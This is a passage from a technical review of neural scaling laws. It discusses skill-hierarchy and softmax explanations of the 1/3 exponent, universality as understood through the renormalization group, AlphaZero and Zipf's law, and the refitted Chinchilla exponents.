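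The evidence for shortcuts at the ratio of 5 is stronger than the evidence for reuse at 1.1. A network that learns a child task before its parent can't be building on the parent's answer, but one that learns the parent first may not be using that answer either. At 1.1 the two reconstructions coincide, so they can't show whether the child reuses the parent. In a separate 60-task hierarchy, learning time was nearly inversely proportional to frequency, and each extra level added about 14%. This modest increase also doesn't show that parents were strict prerequisites.

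### Scaling laws from the shape of a hierarchy

Minniti and colleagues again combine two exponentials to derive a power law for such hierarchies. If the number of computations grows as ρ^d with depth d, and the share of examples needing each one falls as β^(−d), a computation at depth d has a rank of about ρ^d. The frequencies therefore fall with rank k as k^(−(1+α)), where 1 + α = ln β/ln ρ. If ρ is 2 and β is 2.83, α is 1/2 and the exponent for data is 1/3.

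The same exponent can arise without exponential growth. If the number of computations grows as d^u and their frequency falls as d^(−v), then 1 + α = v/u, so u = 2 and v = 3 also give α = 1/2. Trees of very different shapes therefore have the same exponent if the ratio of the two rates is the same. The formula doesn't depend on whether a network reuses the parents' answers or learns shortcuts, except through the assumptions about how hard each computation is to learn.

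The researchers tested three values of α, changing the task frequencies to match. To study scaling with parameters, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks. To study scaling with data, they followed a single wide network for each value of α on 4,088 tasks.

| α | Parameters: predicted exponent | Parameters: fitted exponent | Data: predicted exponent | Data: fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
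| 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 |
| 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 |
| 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 |

The parameter exponents agree well with the predictions, although some networks became unstable late in training and the researchers had to use earlier checkpoints for them. The data exponents are much less reliable. For α = 0.339, the fitted slope was 0.434 in the earlier half of the selected range and 0.116 in the later half, so the value of 0.288 is an average over a flattening curve. Inferring any mechanism from that number would be risky.

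Minniti and colleagues accept that a scaling curve alone can't establish their mechanism. In the setting with α = 0.2, half of the questions in the parameter experiment concerned tasks at the outermost level, which favors direct shortcuts. The close agreement in the exponent therefore isn't evidence that the networks reused intermediate results.

They also studied a task with a known general procedure, turning digits into English number names. They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers and used its training history to build a simplified model from 13 discrete units. This model chose the same next word as the transformer in 84.7% of cases. But the discrete description accounted for only 45 to 53% of the variation in how training steps helped different predictions, while an unrestricted description of the same size accounted for 75 to 79%.

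The transformer had particular difficulty with numbers that contain internal zeros, such as 3002, even though a short program can name them all. When the researchers used such a program to add a training target for a larger transformer, its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and from 61.7% to 89.0% on unseen numbers with internal zeros. With the extra target, the same architecture came much closer to the general procedure than it had under ordinary training. The original loss curve did not show how general the learned solution was.

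### AlphaZero's search and the frequency of board positions

AlphaZero provides a real system that certainly contains search. It is a program developed by DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a hand-written tree search uses these judgments to explore possible continuations. Its playing strength rises as a power of the network's size. (Strength here is a quantity whose logarithm gives the Elo rating familiar from chess.)

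Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, traced this scaling to the frequencies of board positions. They trained networks of different sizes on four games, always with 300 search steps per move, so the improvement with size had to come from the network's judgments. The frequencies of the positions that the programs encountered followed Zipf's law, falling as a power of their rank with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1.0.

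This follows from the game tree. If every position allows b moves and players choose at random, there are b^d possible positions after d moves, and each occurs in a fraction b^(−d) of games. Frequency therefore falls approximately as 1/rank. All positions at the same depth are equally common in this ideal game, so the frequencies form a staircase. Neumann and Gros found that the rules of real games blur the steps into a nearly straight line even when the moves are random. Variation in the effort required blurs the steps in the search example in the same way.

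To test whether the frequencies affect scaling, they changed how randomly the trained programs chose their moves. The exponents of position frequency and playing strength changed together, over a range of randomness in which the programs were no less likely to choose the best moves. This is better evidence than a match between two exponents in a single setting. But the quantization model predicts a linear relation, and this one wasn't linear. With frequency exponents of 1 or less, the model's formula also wouldn't give a falling power law for an infinite list of skills, so the results support its account of the order of learning more than its formula.

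In Connect Four, the networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, although common positions tend to come early in the game and take a conventional solver much longer to solve. Frequency evidently had more effect on the networks' accuracy than the amount of search a position required. Their error rose smoothly as positions became rarer instead of jumping from low to high, probably because related positions share much of what a network has to learn.

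AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the argument from smoothness when that argument is applied to a whole system. Its performance follows a smooth power law that frequencies could plausibly explain, yet it uses general search on every move. However, programmers supplied the search, so AlphaZero doesn't show that a network would learn to search by itself. Its power law also describes playing strength rather than cross-entropy.

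Two of the games, Oware and Checkers, did not follow this pattern. Their playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players remove pieces from the board in both games, so many games end in the same few positions, which become very common. Larger Oware networks judged these late positions better but judged the more important opening positions worse. As the largest Oware network trained, its average error across positions fell, while its error on opening positions fell at first and then rose.

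## Universality: why different details give the same exponent

Unrelated skills, a finely fitted surface, a mixture of fast and slow learners and a deepening search can all give an exponent of 1/3. Physicists have long known that different materials can share the same exponents, and they explain this by showing that most details of a material don't affect its exponents. Some researchers now argue that neural scaling laws work the same way. Where that is true, a measured exponent can't be evidence about those details.

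### Fluids, magnets and repeated averaging

When a sealed container of liquid and vapor warms up, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapor denser, until their densities are equal at a critical temperature. Just below the critical temperature, the difference in density is proportional to a power of how far the temperature is from critical. In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim compared measurements for eight fluids, including neon, with a critical temperature of 44 kelvin, and xenon, with one of 290 kelvin. When he divided each fluid's temperatures and densities by their critical values, the points for all eight fell on nearly the same curve, with an exponent of 1/3. Later work put the exponent at about 0.326. Magnets whose atoms can point only up or down lose their magnetization with the same exponent as they approach their critical temperature.

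Other magnets have different exponents, about 0.37 if the atoms can point in any direction and 1/8 for an up-or-down magnet one atom thick. So the exponent depends on the number of dimensions and on the directions available to the atoms, but not on the chemistry or the strength of the forces. Systems that share their exponents form a universality class.

The renormalization group, which the physicist Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s, explains why most details don't affect the exponent. In a simple version for a magnet, one groups neighboring atoms into blocks, replaces each block with its average, and shrinks the picture until the blocks are as close together as the atoms were. The strengths of the interactions between atoms determine the strengths of those between blocks. One then repeats the procedure with blocks of blocks. At the critical temperature, the strengths approach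 a fixed point, where another round of averaging leaves them unchanged. A system that looks the same at every scale has power laws, because only a power law keeps its form when the unit of length changes.

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) classify departures from the fixed point by how they change under this procedure. Relevant departures grow, irrelevant ones shrink and marginal ones stay the same. Suppose each round doubles the width of the blocks and halves the effect of some detail of the forces. After ten rounds, the blocks are 1,024 atoms wide and less than a thousandth of the effect remains. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant details therefore look more and more alike at larger scales.

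The central limit theorem is a simpler case of universality. If you add independent random numbers with a mean of zero in pairs, divide each sum by √2, and repeat, the variance stays the same. But each round divides the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) by √2 and the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve) by 2. After ten rounds, 1/32 of the skewness and 1/1,024 of the excess kurtosis remain. Someone who saw only the resulting bell curve could work out the variance of the original numbers but couldn't tell whether they came from dice or coin tosses.

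The theorem requires a finite variance. If the chance that a number is larger than x falls only as x^(−a), with a between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the sums approach a different limit. The typical size of a sum of n such numbers grows as n^(1/a) instead of n^(1/2), so the exponent is 2/3 when a = 3/2.

These two cases correspond to two kinds of universality. In strict universality, every member of a class has the same exponent, as with all distributions of finite variance. In loose universality, the exponent varies continuously with one or two features, such as the heaviness of the tail, but no other detail affects it. The distinction matters for loss curves because an exponent can be used to estimate a feature only if it varies with that feature.

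### Explanations that show which details don't matter

The philosopher Robert Batterman distinguishes the question of why a particular system follows a pattern from the question of why many different systems follow it. A complete account of the forces between xenon atoms might explain xenon's exponent, but it would not explain why neon has the same one. On Batterman's reading, the renormalization group answers this second question by showing that the differences between xenon and neon are irrelevant to the exponent.

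Marc Lange, another philosopher, objects that this account may just be an ordinary explanation, one that cites features the systems share, such as dimension and symmetry. The objection seems reasonable, but it doesn't change what we can infer from loss curves. On either reading, if an explanation of a shared exponent shows that some detail is irrelevant, the exponent can't be evidence about that detail.

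In 2013 Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and colleagues measured how much information averaging removes, using Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine each combination of a model's parameters. In one of their models, particles hop along a line, with a separate probability for each length of hop. An observer who sees the particles after one hop can estimate all of these probabilities. After many hops, the distribution of the particles depends almost entirely on three combinations of the probabilities, which set how fast the number of particles changes, how fast the particles drift and how fast they spread. The other combinations have effects too small to measure without an enormous amount of data.

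In the terms used for loss curves, most of the hopping probabilities are identifiable in principle but not in practice. Machta, Sethna and colleagues found a similar loss of information in a model of a magnet, where only a few combinations of parameters affect its observable behavior at large scales. They suggest that this is why simple theories can describe complicated systems. It also means that a simple theory may describe a system well but reveal very little about its parts.

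### An exponent of 1/3 from softmax

The clearest candidate for strict universality in neural networks comes from the softmax function. Softmax gives an outcome a probability close to 1 only if its raw score, or logit, is far above all the others. A network that has to learn peaked distributions therefore needs widely spread logits.

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* studies this in a network with a single layer of weights. A student network learns to match a fixed teacher network of the same form, on random inputs with no power-law structure. If the student starts with small weights, it soon ranks the outcomes almost as the teacher does. After that, training mainly increases β, the standard deviation of the student's logits.

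The exponent follows in four steps:

1. When β is large, the loss is proportional to 1/β.
2. The gradient, −dL/dβ, is then proportional to 1/β².
3. Gradient descent increases β in proportion to the gradient, so dβ/dt ∝ 1/β². It follows that β³ ∝ t, and β grows as t^(1/3).
4. The loss, which is proportional to 1/β, falls as t^(−1/3).

Doubling β halves the loss, but it takes eight times as much training in total because the gradient keeps getting weaker.

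The paper derives the first step from an expansion for large β. Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, give a more intuitive argument. Suppose the teacher is certain of the right outcome on every input, and the student ranks the outcomes correctly. The student is unsure only where its two highest logits are close together. Let Δ be the gap between them divided by β. The loss on that input is about ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)), which is negligible unless Δ is smaller than a few times 1/β. If ρ is the density of gaps near zero, the average is

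L(β) ≈ ρ · ∫ ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)) dΔ = (π²/12) · ρ/β

with the integral running from zero to infinity. As β grows, the student remains unsure of a smaller and smaller share of inputs, and only these inputs still contribute to learning.

In this mechanism, the exponent depends on how common very small gaps are, and everything else about the inputs affects only the constant. If very small gaps were rare, with a density proportional to Δ instead of a constant, the loss would fall as 1/β² and the same steps would give an exponent of 1/2. If no gap were smaller than some minimum, the loss would fall exponentially in β, and as 1/t in training time. An exponent of 1/3 is therefore evidence, within this mechanism, that near ties between the top two outcomes are not especially rare.

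The exponent stayed at about 1/3 when the researchers gave the inputs power-law structure, added layers, or trained a different network on images of handwritten digits. But the power law holds only when β is larger than about √(2 ln n), where n is the number of possible outcomes, and still much smaller than the teacher's value. When the teacher's distributions were nearly flat, the loss fell almost exponentially.

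Training choices can also change the exponent. Kühn and colleagues calculated that if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls as t^(−γ), the loss falls as t^(−(1−γ)/3). With γ = 1/2, the loss exponent in training steps is therefore 1/6. It stays at 1/3 only if one measures training by dynamic time, the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In their model, the share of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of 1/3 at a constant learning rate, but that exponent comes from random noise in the updates and rises to 5/12 when γ is 1/2. Two measures of the same network can therefore have the same exponent under one learning-rate schedule and different exponents under another.

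### From the output layer to attention

The theory applies to language models only if next-token distributions are peaked enough. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* uses 1.69 nats, the irreducible loss in the original Chinchilla fit, as an upper limit on the average entropy of these distributions. If the logits were normally distributed, matching this entropy would require a standard deviation of about 6.9, well above the threshold of roughly 4.6 for the same vocabulary size.

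Liu and Gore tested the prediction on saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of public language models. They fitted each model's loss with a constant plus a power of dynamic time. After they subtracted the constants, the curves for models of different sizes fell on nearly the same line. The exponents were close to 1/3, ranging from 0.31 to 0.37 for four Pythia models. OLMo, another family of public models, gave similar results.

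The agreement among models of different sizes is better evidence than a single fitted slope, although each model has its own fitted constant and the fits leave out the earliest part of training. The internal measurements matched the predictions less well. The spread of the output logits at first grew with an exponent close to 1/3, as predicted, but later stopped growing while the loss continued to fall as before. The researchers suggested that the network was still rotating its weights towards better directions, but their derivation doesn't explain why that would give the same exponent.

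In September 2026, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* offered a different explanation. Language models also use softmax in attention, the operation that decides how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. An attention head, the unit that performs this operation, needs widely spread logits to concentrate on a few tokens.

The paper tests a small model with two softmax functions, one in the middle and one at the output, and varies how peaked a distribution each has to learn. The loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 if at least one of the distributions was sharply peaked, and could fall much faster if neither was. When only the middle distribution was peaked, the output layer finished learning early and the middle logits kept growing as t^(1/3). The first step of the derivation, loss proportional to 1/β, also holds for error measures other than cross-entropy.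 The paper proves it for any measure that is zero only when the learned and target distributions match and that changes smoothly with bounded slope, as long as near ties occur.

In Pythia's largest model, the logits of some attention heads grew with an exponent close to 1/3 late in training, while those of the output layer did not. To bypass the output softmax, the researchers then trained a small Pythia model to reproduce another model's logits using squared error. The spread of the output logits leveled off, but some attention logits kept growing, and the late part of the loss curve again had an exponent of about 1/3.

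This is good evidence that the output layer isn't the only cause. It is also an example of underdetermination. Between February and September, the proposed source of the power law changed from the output layer to attention, although the predicted loss curve was the same for both. Only measurements of the logits inside the network gave a reason to prefer one over the other.

### Fixed exponents or exponents from the data

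Liu and Gore extend the idea to the size of the network. They propose that current language models belong to one universality class, with the loss formula

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is dynamic time, m is the width of the network and ℓ is its number of layers. The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. The depth term comes from many similar layers averaging out their errors. On this view, the exponents are fixed, and the data and the architecture change only the coefficients.

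The exponent for parameters then follows from how the number of parameters N depends on width m and depth ℓ, which is roughly N = 12m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, both are proportional to N^(1/3), so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). Making a network wider without adding layers would instead reduce the width term as N^(−1/2) and leave the depth term unchanged. The exponent for parameters is therefore universal only among networks whose width and depth grow in proportion.

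This growth also makes the two causes harder to separate. In the Farseer model family, width is exactly proportional to depth, and Liu and Gore note that its losses can't determine c_m and c_ℓ individually, because many pairs of coefficients give the same sum. Even a researcher who accepted their whole theory couldn't tell from these losses how much of the error came from interference between features and how much from a lack of layers.

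Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing. Most of their fits fix the exponents in advance, so these fits show that 1/3 is compatible with the data but don't rule out other values. The fitted coefficients differ between model families, as Liu and Gore expect, but the differences are modest compared with the uncertainties.

The older and more common view is that exponents come from the data. The skill and spectral models take this view, as does *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025), which derives an exponent of 2s/(2s + 1/b). Here b describes how steeply the variances of the data's principal directions fall, and s describes how smooth the target function is. If s = 1/8, the exponent is 1/3 when b = 2 and 1/2 when b = 4. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that exponents also depend on how researchers preprocess the data and on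 whether a network learns its own features.

Cagnetta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view on real text. They predicted two exponents from the statistics of language, and also measured how well a model predicted a token from the previous n tokens, for different values of n. The curves of loss against the amount of data looked quite different for different n, but nearly coincided when both quantities were rescaled by powers of n measured from the text, much as the densities of Guggenheim's fluids had. This is a more demanding test than matching one slope, because many curves have to agree. The exponents were similar for different transformer architectures but differed between the two collections of text, which suggests loose rather than strict universality.

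Liu and Gore suggest that both views could be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's output distributions are still fairly flat, and the exponent may depend on the data. Later they become peaked, and the softmax mechanism sets the exponent. This is plausible, but it makes strict universality harder to refute, since anyone could attribute a deviating exponent to the early stage. The proposal is testable only if researchers identify the stage without relying on the exponent, for example from the spread of the logits.

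### Power laws from random walks

Experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* bear on both views. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a graph, a set of points joined by links. At each step, the walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbor. Their main graph had 8,192 points and about 53,000 links placed at random, so a typical point had around 13 neighbors. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the correlations along the walk followed a power law.

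The loss nevertheless followed a power law, at least approximately. When loss was fitted against the number of parameters, the best power law had about one seventh of the mean squared error of the best exponential. This is evidence against the claim that every power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data.

The researchers then trained transformers on text increasingly close to real language, starting with text in which each token depended only on the one before, then text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and finally ordinary web text.

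| Training data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walk, 8,192 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text with dependence on one token | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The data exponents are fairly stable across the four kinds of text, which looks like universality, but they are near 1/2 rather than 1/3. The parameter exponents fall by about half as the text becomes more realistic. The parameter exponent for web text was about 0.35 instead of 0.5 with another way of setting initial weights and learning rates, and somewhat different batches and context lengths. So this exponent depends on both the data and the training setup.

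These results support half of Liu and Gore's position, since power laws can appear without power laws in the data, but their exponents are not all the same. Liu and Gore could reply that the small transformers had not entered the regime where the softmax theory applies. The estimated entropy of the training texts was 3.2 to 5.4 nats per token, well above the 1.69 nats the theory assumes for language. Simple counting also suggests a different universality class. If a learner estimates the probability of each step of the walk from how often that step has occurred, its reducible loss falls as 1/D, with an exponent of 1.

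### Renormalizing a neural network

Most of these arguments use the idea of universality without the averaging procedure that justifies it in physics. Peraza Coppola and colleagues do carry out that procedure, for a restricted kind of network. They start with an extremely wide network whose behavior depends on principal directions, the kth of which has variance proportional to k^(−(1+α)). With D examples and a fixed level of training noise, the network can learn roughly the first D^(1/(1+α)) directions. The unlearned directions correspond to the small-scale details in a magnet. They average over these directions a few at a time, rescale the rest and calculate how the remaining description changes.

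If the strength of the target in direction k falls as k^(−(1+b)), the average loss has two parts, with exponents b/(1+α) and α/(1+α). The part with the smaller exponent dominates in the long run. For example, with α = 1/2 and b = 1, the smaller exponent is 1/3.

Next, they add a weak nonlinear term, which can represent the effects of finite width or a different loss function. This term changes the loss at any given amount of data, but its contribution falls with a larger exponent than the original loss. With α = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the slowest correction has an exponent of 0.33, compared with 0.17 for the main part of the loss. The curves with and without the term therefore approach the same slope.

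The nonlinear term is irrelevant at large D, as is the shape of individual transitions in the skill model, so this is universality in the proper sense. It is the loose kind because α and b still determine the exponent.

Because the corrections fall as power laws themselves, Peraza Coppola and colleagues expect that they may still be significant at any realistic amount of data. The slope measured on a real loss curve can therefore differ from the universal one even if the theory is correct. Their method assumes weak nonlinearity and strong regularization, and it is unclear how far it extends to large language models, which learn their own features.

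### What an exponent can reveal

The comparison with physics works better as an explanation of why different mechanisms can produce the same curve than as a reason to expect one exponent everywhere. Physicists have measured critical exponents to three digits and can check several for the same material, whereas most measured exponents for neural networks come from limited ranges and depend on an estimated floor. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also point out that nobody has a precise definition of scale for data or networks, or a standard way to average over it. Averaging a loss over tokens is a single average, and doesn't by itself make any detail irrelevant in the physicists' sense.

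The softmax derivation needs only an expansion for large β and an integral over time, so it doesn't use the renormalization group either. Its exponent is robust because most smooth distributions of gaps have positive density at zero. This is a good reason to expect many networks to behave alike, even without a critical point or repeated averaging.

The word "universality" can also cause confusion. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, distinguish its use in statistical physics, where strongly correlated systems share measured exponents, from its use in random matrix theory, where a few global parameters determine a system's properties. They apply the second idea to the power-law spectra of trained networks and find three independent sources for them: correlations in the data, the progress of training and structure built into the model.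 Tracing a loss exponent to a power-law spectrum inside the network would therefore not show where that spectrum came from.

In one case, Kühn and colleagues combine strict and loose universality in a single formula. They consider many subtasks with frequencies proportional to k^(−ν) and assume that the error on each falls with the softmax exponent of 1/3. The total error then falls with an exponent of 1/3 or 1 − 1/ν, whichever is smaller. The second expression is the data exponent of the skill model, since ν is 1 + α.

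| Frequency exponent ν | 1 − 1/ν | Exponent of the total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

(At exactly ν = 1.5, the power law also has a slowly growing logarithmic factor.) If we knew that a network followed this formula, we could infer from a measured exponent of 0.29 that ν is 1.4. But if the exponent were 1/3, we could infer only that ν is at least 1.5, because in that range the exponent no longer depends on the frequencies.

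An exponent therefore identifies at most a class of mechanisms, and an exponent of 1/3 may not even do that, because it is compatible with more than one class. The softmax class can also include both models that rely on heuristics and models that search internally. A transformer that relied on thousands of narrow rules and one that ran a general search would both use softmax in their attention heads and at their output. If sharply focused attention limited how fast each of them learned, both would have an exponent of 1/3.

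## What the aggregate curve does rule out

Loss curves can eliminate some candidate mechanisms. Many mechanisms share an exponent of 1/3, but many others don't produce a power law at all. Among those that do, some make incompatible predictions about a second curve, such as loss against data instead of parameters. Loss curves also limit how much a newly learned mechanism can have contributed to the average loss.

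### A power law needs many timescales or a slowing process

The easiest mechanism to exclude is a set of equally frequent skills that a network learns at the same rate, because the average loss then falls exponentially. Suppose the reducible loss falls from 1.6 nats at x = 1 to 0.2 at x = 512. At x = 64, an exponential through these two points gives 1.24 nats, while a power law through them gives 0.40. That difference is too large to be ordinary measurement noise. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that, for loss against model size, power-law fits had 5 to 100 times lower mean squared error than exponential fits, with one exception.

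The same reasoning limits any mixture of exponentials with positive weights. At time t, the slope of such a mixture on log-log axes is t times the average rate, weighted by the loss each component still contributes. A slope of 1/3 therefore means an average rate of 1/(3t). To match that slope at both 1,000 and one million steps, one component must have a rate of at least 1/3,000 per step and another a rate of at most 1/3,000,000. So if the power law holds over that range, the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

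The curve requires a wide spread of rates among its components, but it doesn't show whether those components are skills. For example, if the rates are proportional to the frequencies of skills, and these frequencies fall with rank k as k^(−3/2), the rates of the first 100 skills span a factor of 1,000.

Equal frequencies alone don't rule out a power law. In the experiments with random walks on a graph, the walks visited all points about equally often, but a learner that counts steps has an error of about 1/D at each point, so every component is itself a power law. The softmax mechanism, in which learning slows as the gradient weakens, also doesn't require components to learn at different rates. A long power law therefore implies either components with very different timescales or a process that slows as it proceeds.

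### Testing two exponents together

A theory with one adjustable number can match any single exponent, but a second exponent can contradict it. In the quantization model by Michaud and colleagues, the exponent for parameters, α_N, determines the exponent for data:

α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N)

The original Chinchilla fit had exponents of 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The formula predicts a data exponent of 0.253 from the parameter exponent, which is fairly close. The theory of fitting a surface with linear pieces did worse, since it predicts equal exponents.

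Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reversed this result in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the more than 400 training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its point. Their refit gave exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of about 0.02.

| Mechanism | Relation between exponents | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
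| Discrete skills, learning time proportional to 1/frequency | α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N) | 0.258 |
| Regression with a fixed penalty | α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N) | 0.258 |
| Surface fitted with linear pieces | Equal | 0.348 |
| Regression without a penalty | Equal | 0.348 |
| Softmax, with width and depth growing together | Both 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Refitted Chinchilla value | | 0.366 |

The prediction for discrete skills is now more than four standard errors too low, if the errors in the two exponents are independent. The last three theories in the table are all within two standard errors. Regression with a fixed penalty involves no skills, but it fails too because it implies the same relation between the exponents. The data therefore count against any mechanism that implies this relation.

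There are good reasons to prefer the refit. One of the lead authors later confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper also reported an implausibly narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent a relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the points again and found an interval about 0.045 wide.

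The conflict also appears in the power a, which equals α_D/(α_N + α_D). Under the quantization relation, a becomes 1/(2 + α_N), which is always below 1/2 and is 0.43 when α_N is 0.348. The refit gives 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the newer extraction gives about 0.50. The case against the relation doesn't rest on the refit alone. Two other methods in the original Chinchilla paper, which don't use the fitted formula, also led to the conclusion that parameters and data should grow at equal rates, which makes a equal to 1/2.

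### Learning skills one after another

The failed prediction depended on the assumption that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, which a defender of discrete skills can give up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. Under that assumption, the rarer task would take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long.

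The researchers trace this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. In plain gradient descent, updates are proportional to the gradient, so a skill that is a tenth as frequent gets updates a tenth as large. The experiment used Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the size of each parameter's updates. Sign descent, a simpler version of Adam, uses the gradient only to choose each parameter's direction and moves every parameter by the same amount. At first, the common skill determines most of the directions. Once the network has learned it, the rare skill determines them and gets full-size updates.

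The domino model is the extreme case, in which the network learns skills one after another and each takes the same time. The number of skills learned after S steps is proportional to S, and the reducible loss falls as S^(−α), with the same exponent as for parameters. If training uses fresh text at every step, the exponent for data is also α, and the conflict with the refit disappears.

A strict order is unrealistic for a long Zipfian list, but here too the exponent doesn't depend on it. In a more general model by Liu and colleagues, skills compete for a limited amount of progress per step. If p_i is the frequency of skill i and u_i is the part of it that the network hasn't yet learned, then

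du_i/dt = −η · p_i · u_i / (Σ p_j · u_j + W)

where η sets the speed and W is the amount of progress lost to noise. If W is zero, adding up the progress on all skills gives η per unit of time, whatever the frequencies are. The total amount learned therefore grows in proportion to t, and the exponent is α even when neighboring skills overlap.

With some noise, the equation gives both exponents, one early in training and the other later. As the network learns, the sum in the denominator shrinks. Once the sum is far below W, the denominator is almost constant, so each skill improves at a rate proportional to its own frequency and the exponent returns to α/(1 + α). With α = 1/3, the slope in training steps would change from 1/3 to 1/4.

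Experiments with real networks support neither extreme. When Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask sparse parity experiment with four settings of Adam, the settings that worked best gave exponents mostly between those of the quantization and domino models. In the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81, which also lies between the quantization model's −1 and the domino model's value of about −0.71.

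### Does the repair make the theory untestable?

If learning time is proportional to p^(−s) and s can take any value, a theory of discrete skills can fit any pair of exponents. The original Chinchilla values require s = 0.89, and the refitted values require s = 0.71. Because α and s are both free parameters, the two measured exponents only determine their values and can't test the theory.

The domino model avoids this by fixing s at 1/(1 + α), so it still predicts one exponent from the other. It also predicts that switching from plain gradient descent to sign descent should change the exponent for steps but not the one for parameters. The evidence is mixed. In the parity experiments, the exponent for parameters also varied with the optimizer settings, perhaps because training stopped after 100,000 steps whether or not a network had learned all it could.

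The repair is reasonable because it is based on a separate observation about optimizers and makes its own predictions. But it weakens the evidence for discrete skills. The original values of 0.34 and 0.28 seemed to support that hypothesis, and so would the refitted 0.35 and 0.37 if the domino model were allowed as an alternative. A hypothesis that fits either result gets little support from the one that occurred. To regain that support, its defenders would have to predict the relation from the optimizer before measuring the exponents.

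### When parameters and data interact

The Chinchilla exponents come from a formula that adds an error due to limited parameters to an error due to limited data. In such a formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found otherwise in 404 combinations of model size and data from the Farseer family. Extra data generally helped larger networks more. The researchers therefore proposed a joint formula with an additional exponent k:

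L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is the additive formula when k is 1, but the measured interaction requires k below 1. Two formulas for the reducible loss illustrate the effect, N^(−1/3) + D^(−1/3) and (1/N + 1/D)^(1/3). In both, the exponent is 1/3 for either resource when the other is unlimited.

| Network size N | Loss removed by going from D = 1 to D = 8, additive | Loss removed, joint |
|---|---|---|
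| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The joint surface can therefore distinguish theories that have the same two exponents. Liu and Gore's formula is additive, although they expect this only for large, well-trained models and treat interactions as smaller corrections. Maloney and colleagues' regression model has exactly the joint form in the table when its α is 1/3. In the simplest version of the quantization model, the scarcer resource alone limits how many skills the network learns, an even stronger interaction. But larger networks might also benefit more from extra data because they need fewer examples to learn each skill, so the interaction doesn't identify a mechanism either.

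Adding k reduced the average error on held-out runs within the range of the fit from about 0.8% to 0.4% or less. For much larger models, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of runs but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. The evidence for an interaction is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

The interaction also weakens the test of the quantization model. In the joint formula, the exponent for parameters is αk when data are plentiful, but an additive fit may give different exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* recommends fitting the loss against each resource while holding the other fixed. A decisive test of the relation between exponents would need such fits.

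### Language statistics or a fixed exponent

A theory can also predict an exponent from measurements other than the loss curve. Cagnetta and colleagues used language statistics to derive data exponents of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText. Both are more than seven standard errors below the 1/3 that the softmax theory predicts for later training. If these exponents are right, a data exponent of 1/3 can't apply to every text and every stage of training.

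The two theories describe slightly different resources. Cagnetta and colleagues limit the amount of text and make sure model size and compute don't constrain performance. The softmax theory concerns the number of training steps and applies to the amount of data only when each step uses fresh text.

Both sources of error could be present in one training run, and Liu and Gore suggest that the data determine the exponent early on and softmax determines it later. Simply adding the two errors would give the opposite order, because the softmax term, D^(−1/3), shrinks faster than the data term, D^(−0.185), and the slope moves towards 0.185 as D grows. Liu and Gore's order requires the part of the loss that depends on language statistics to start falling faster at some point.

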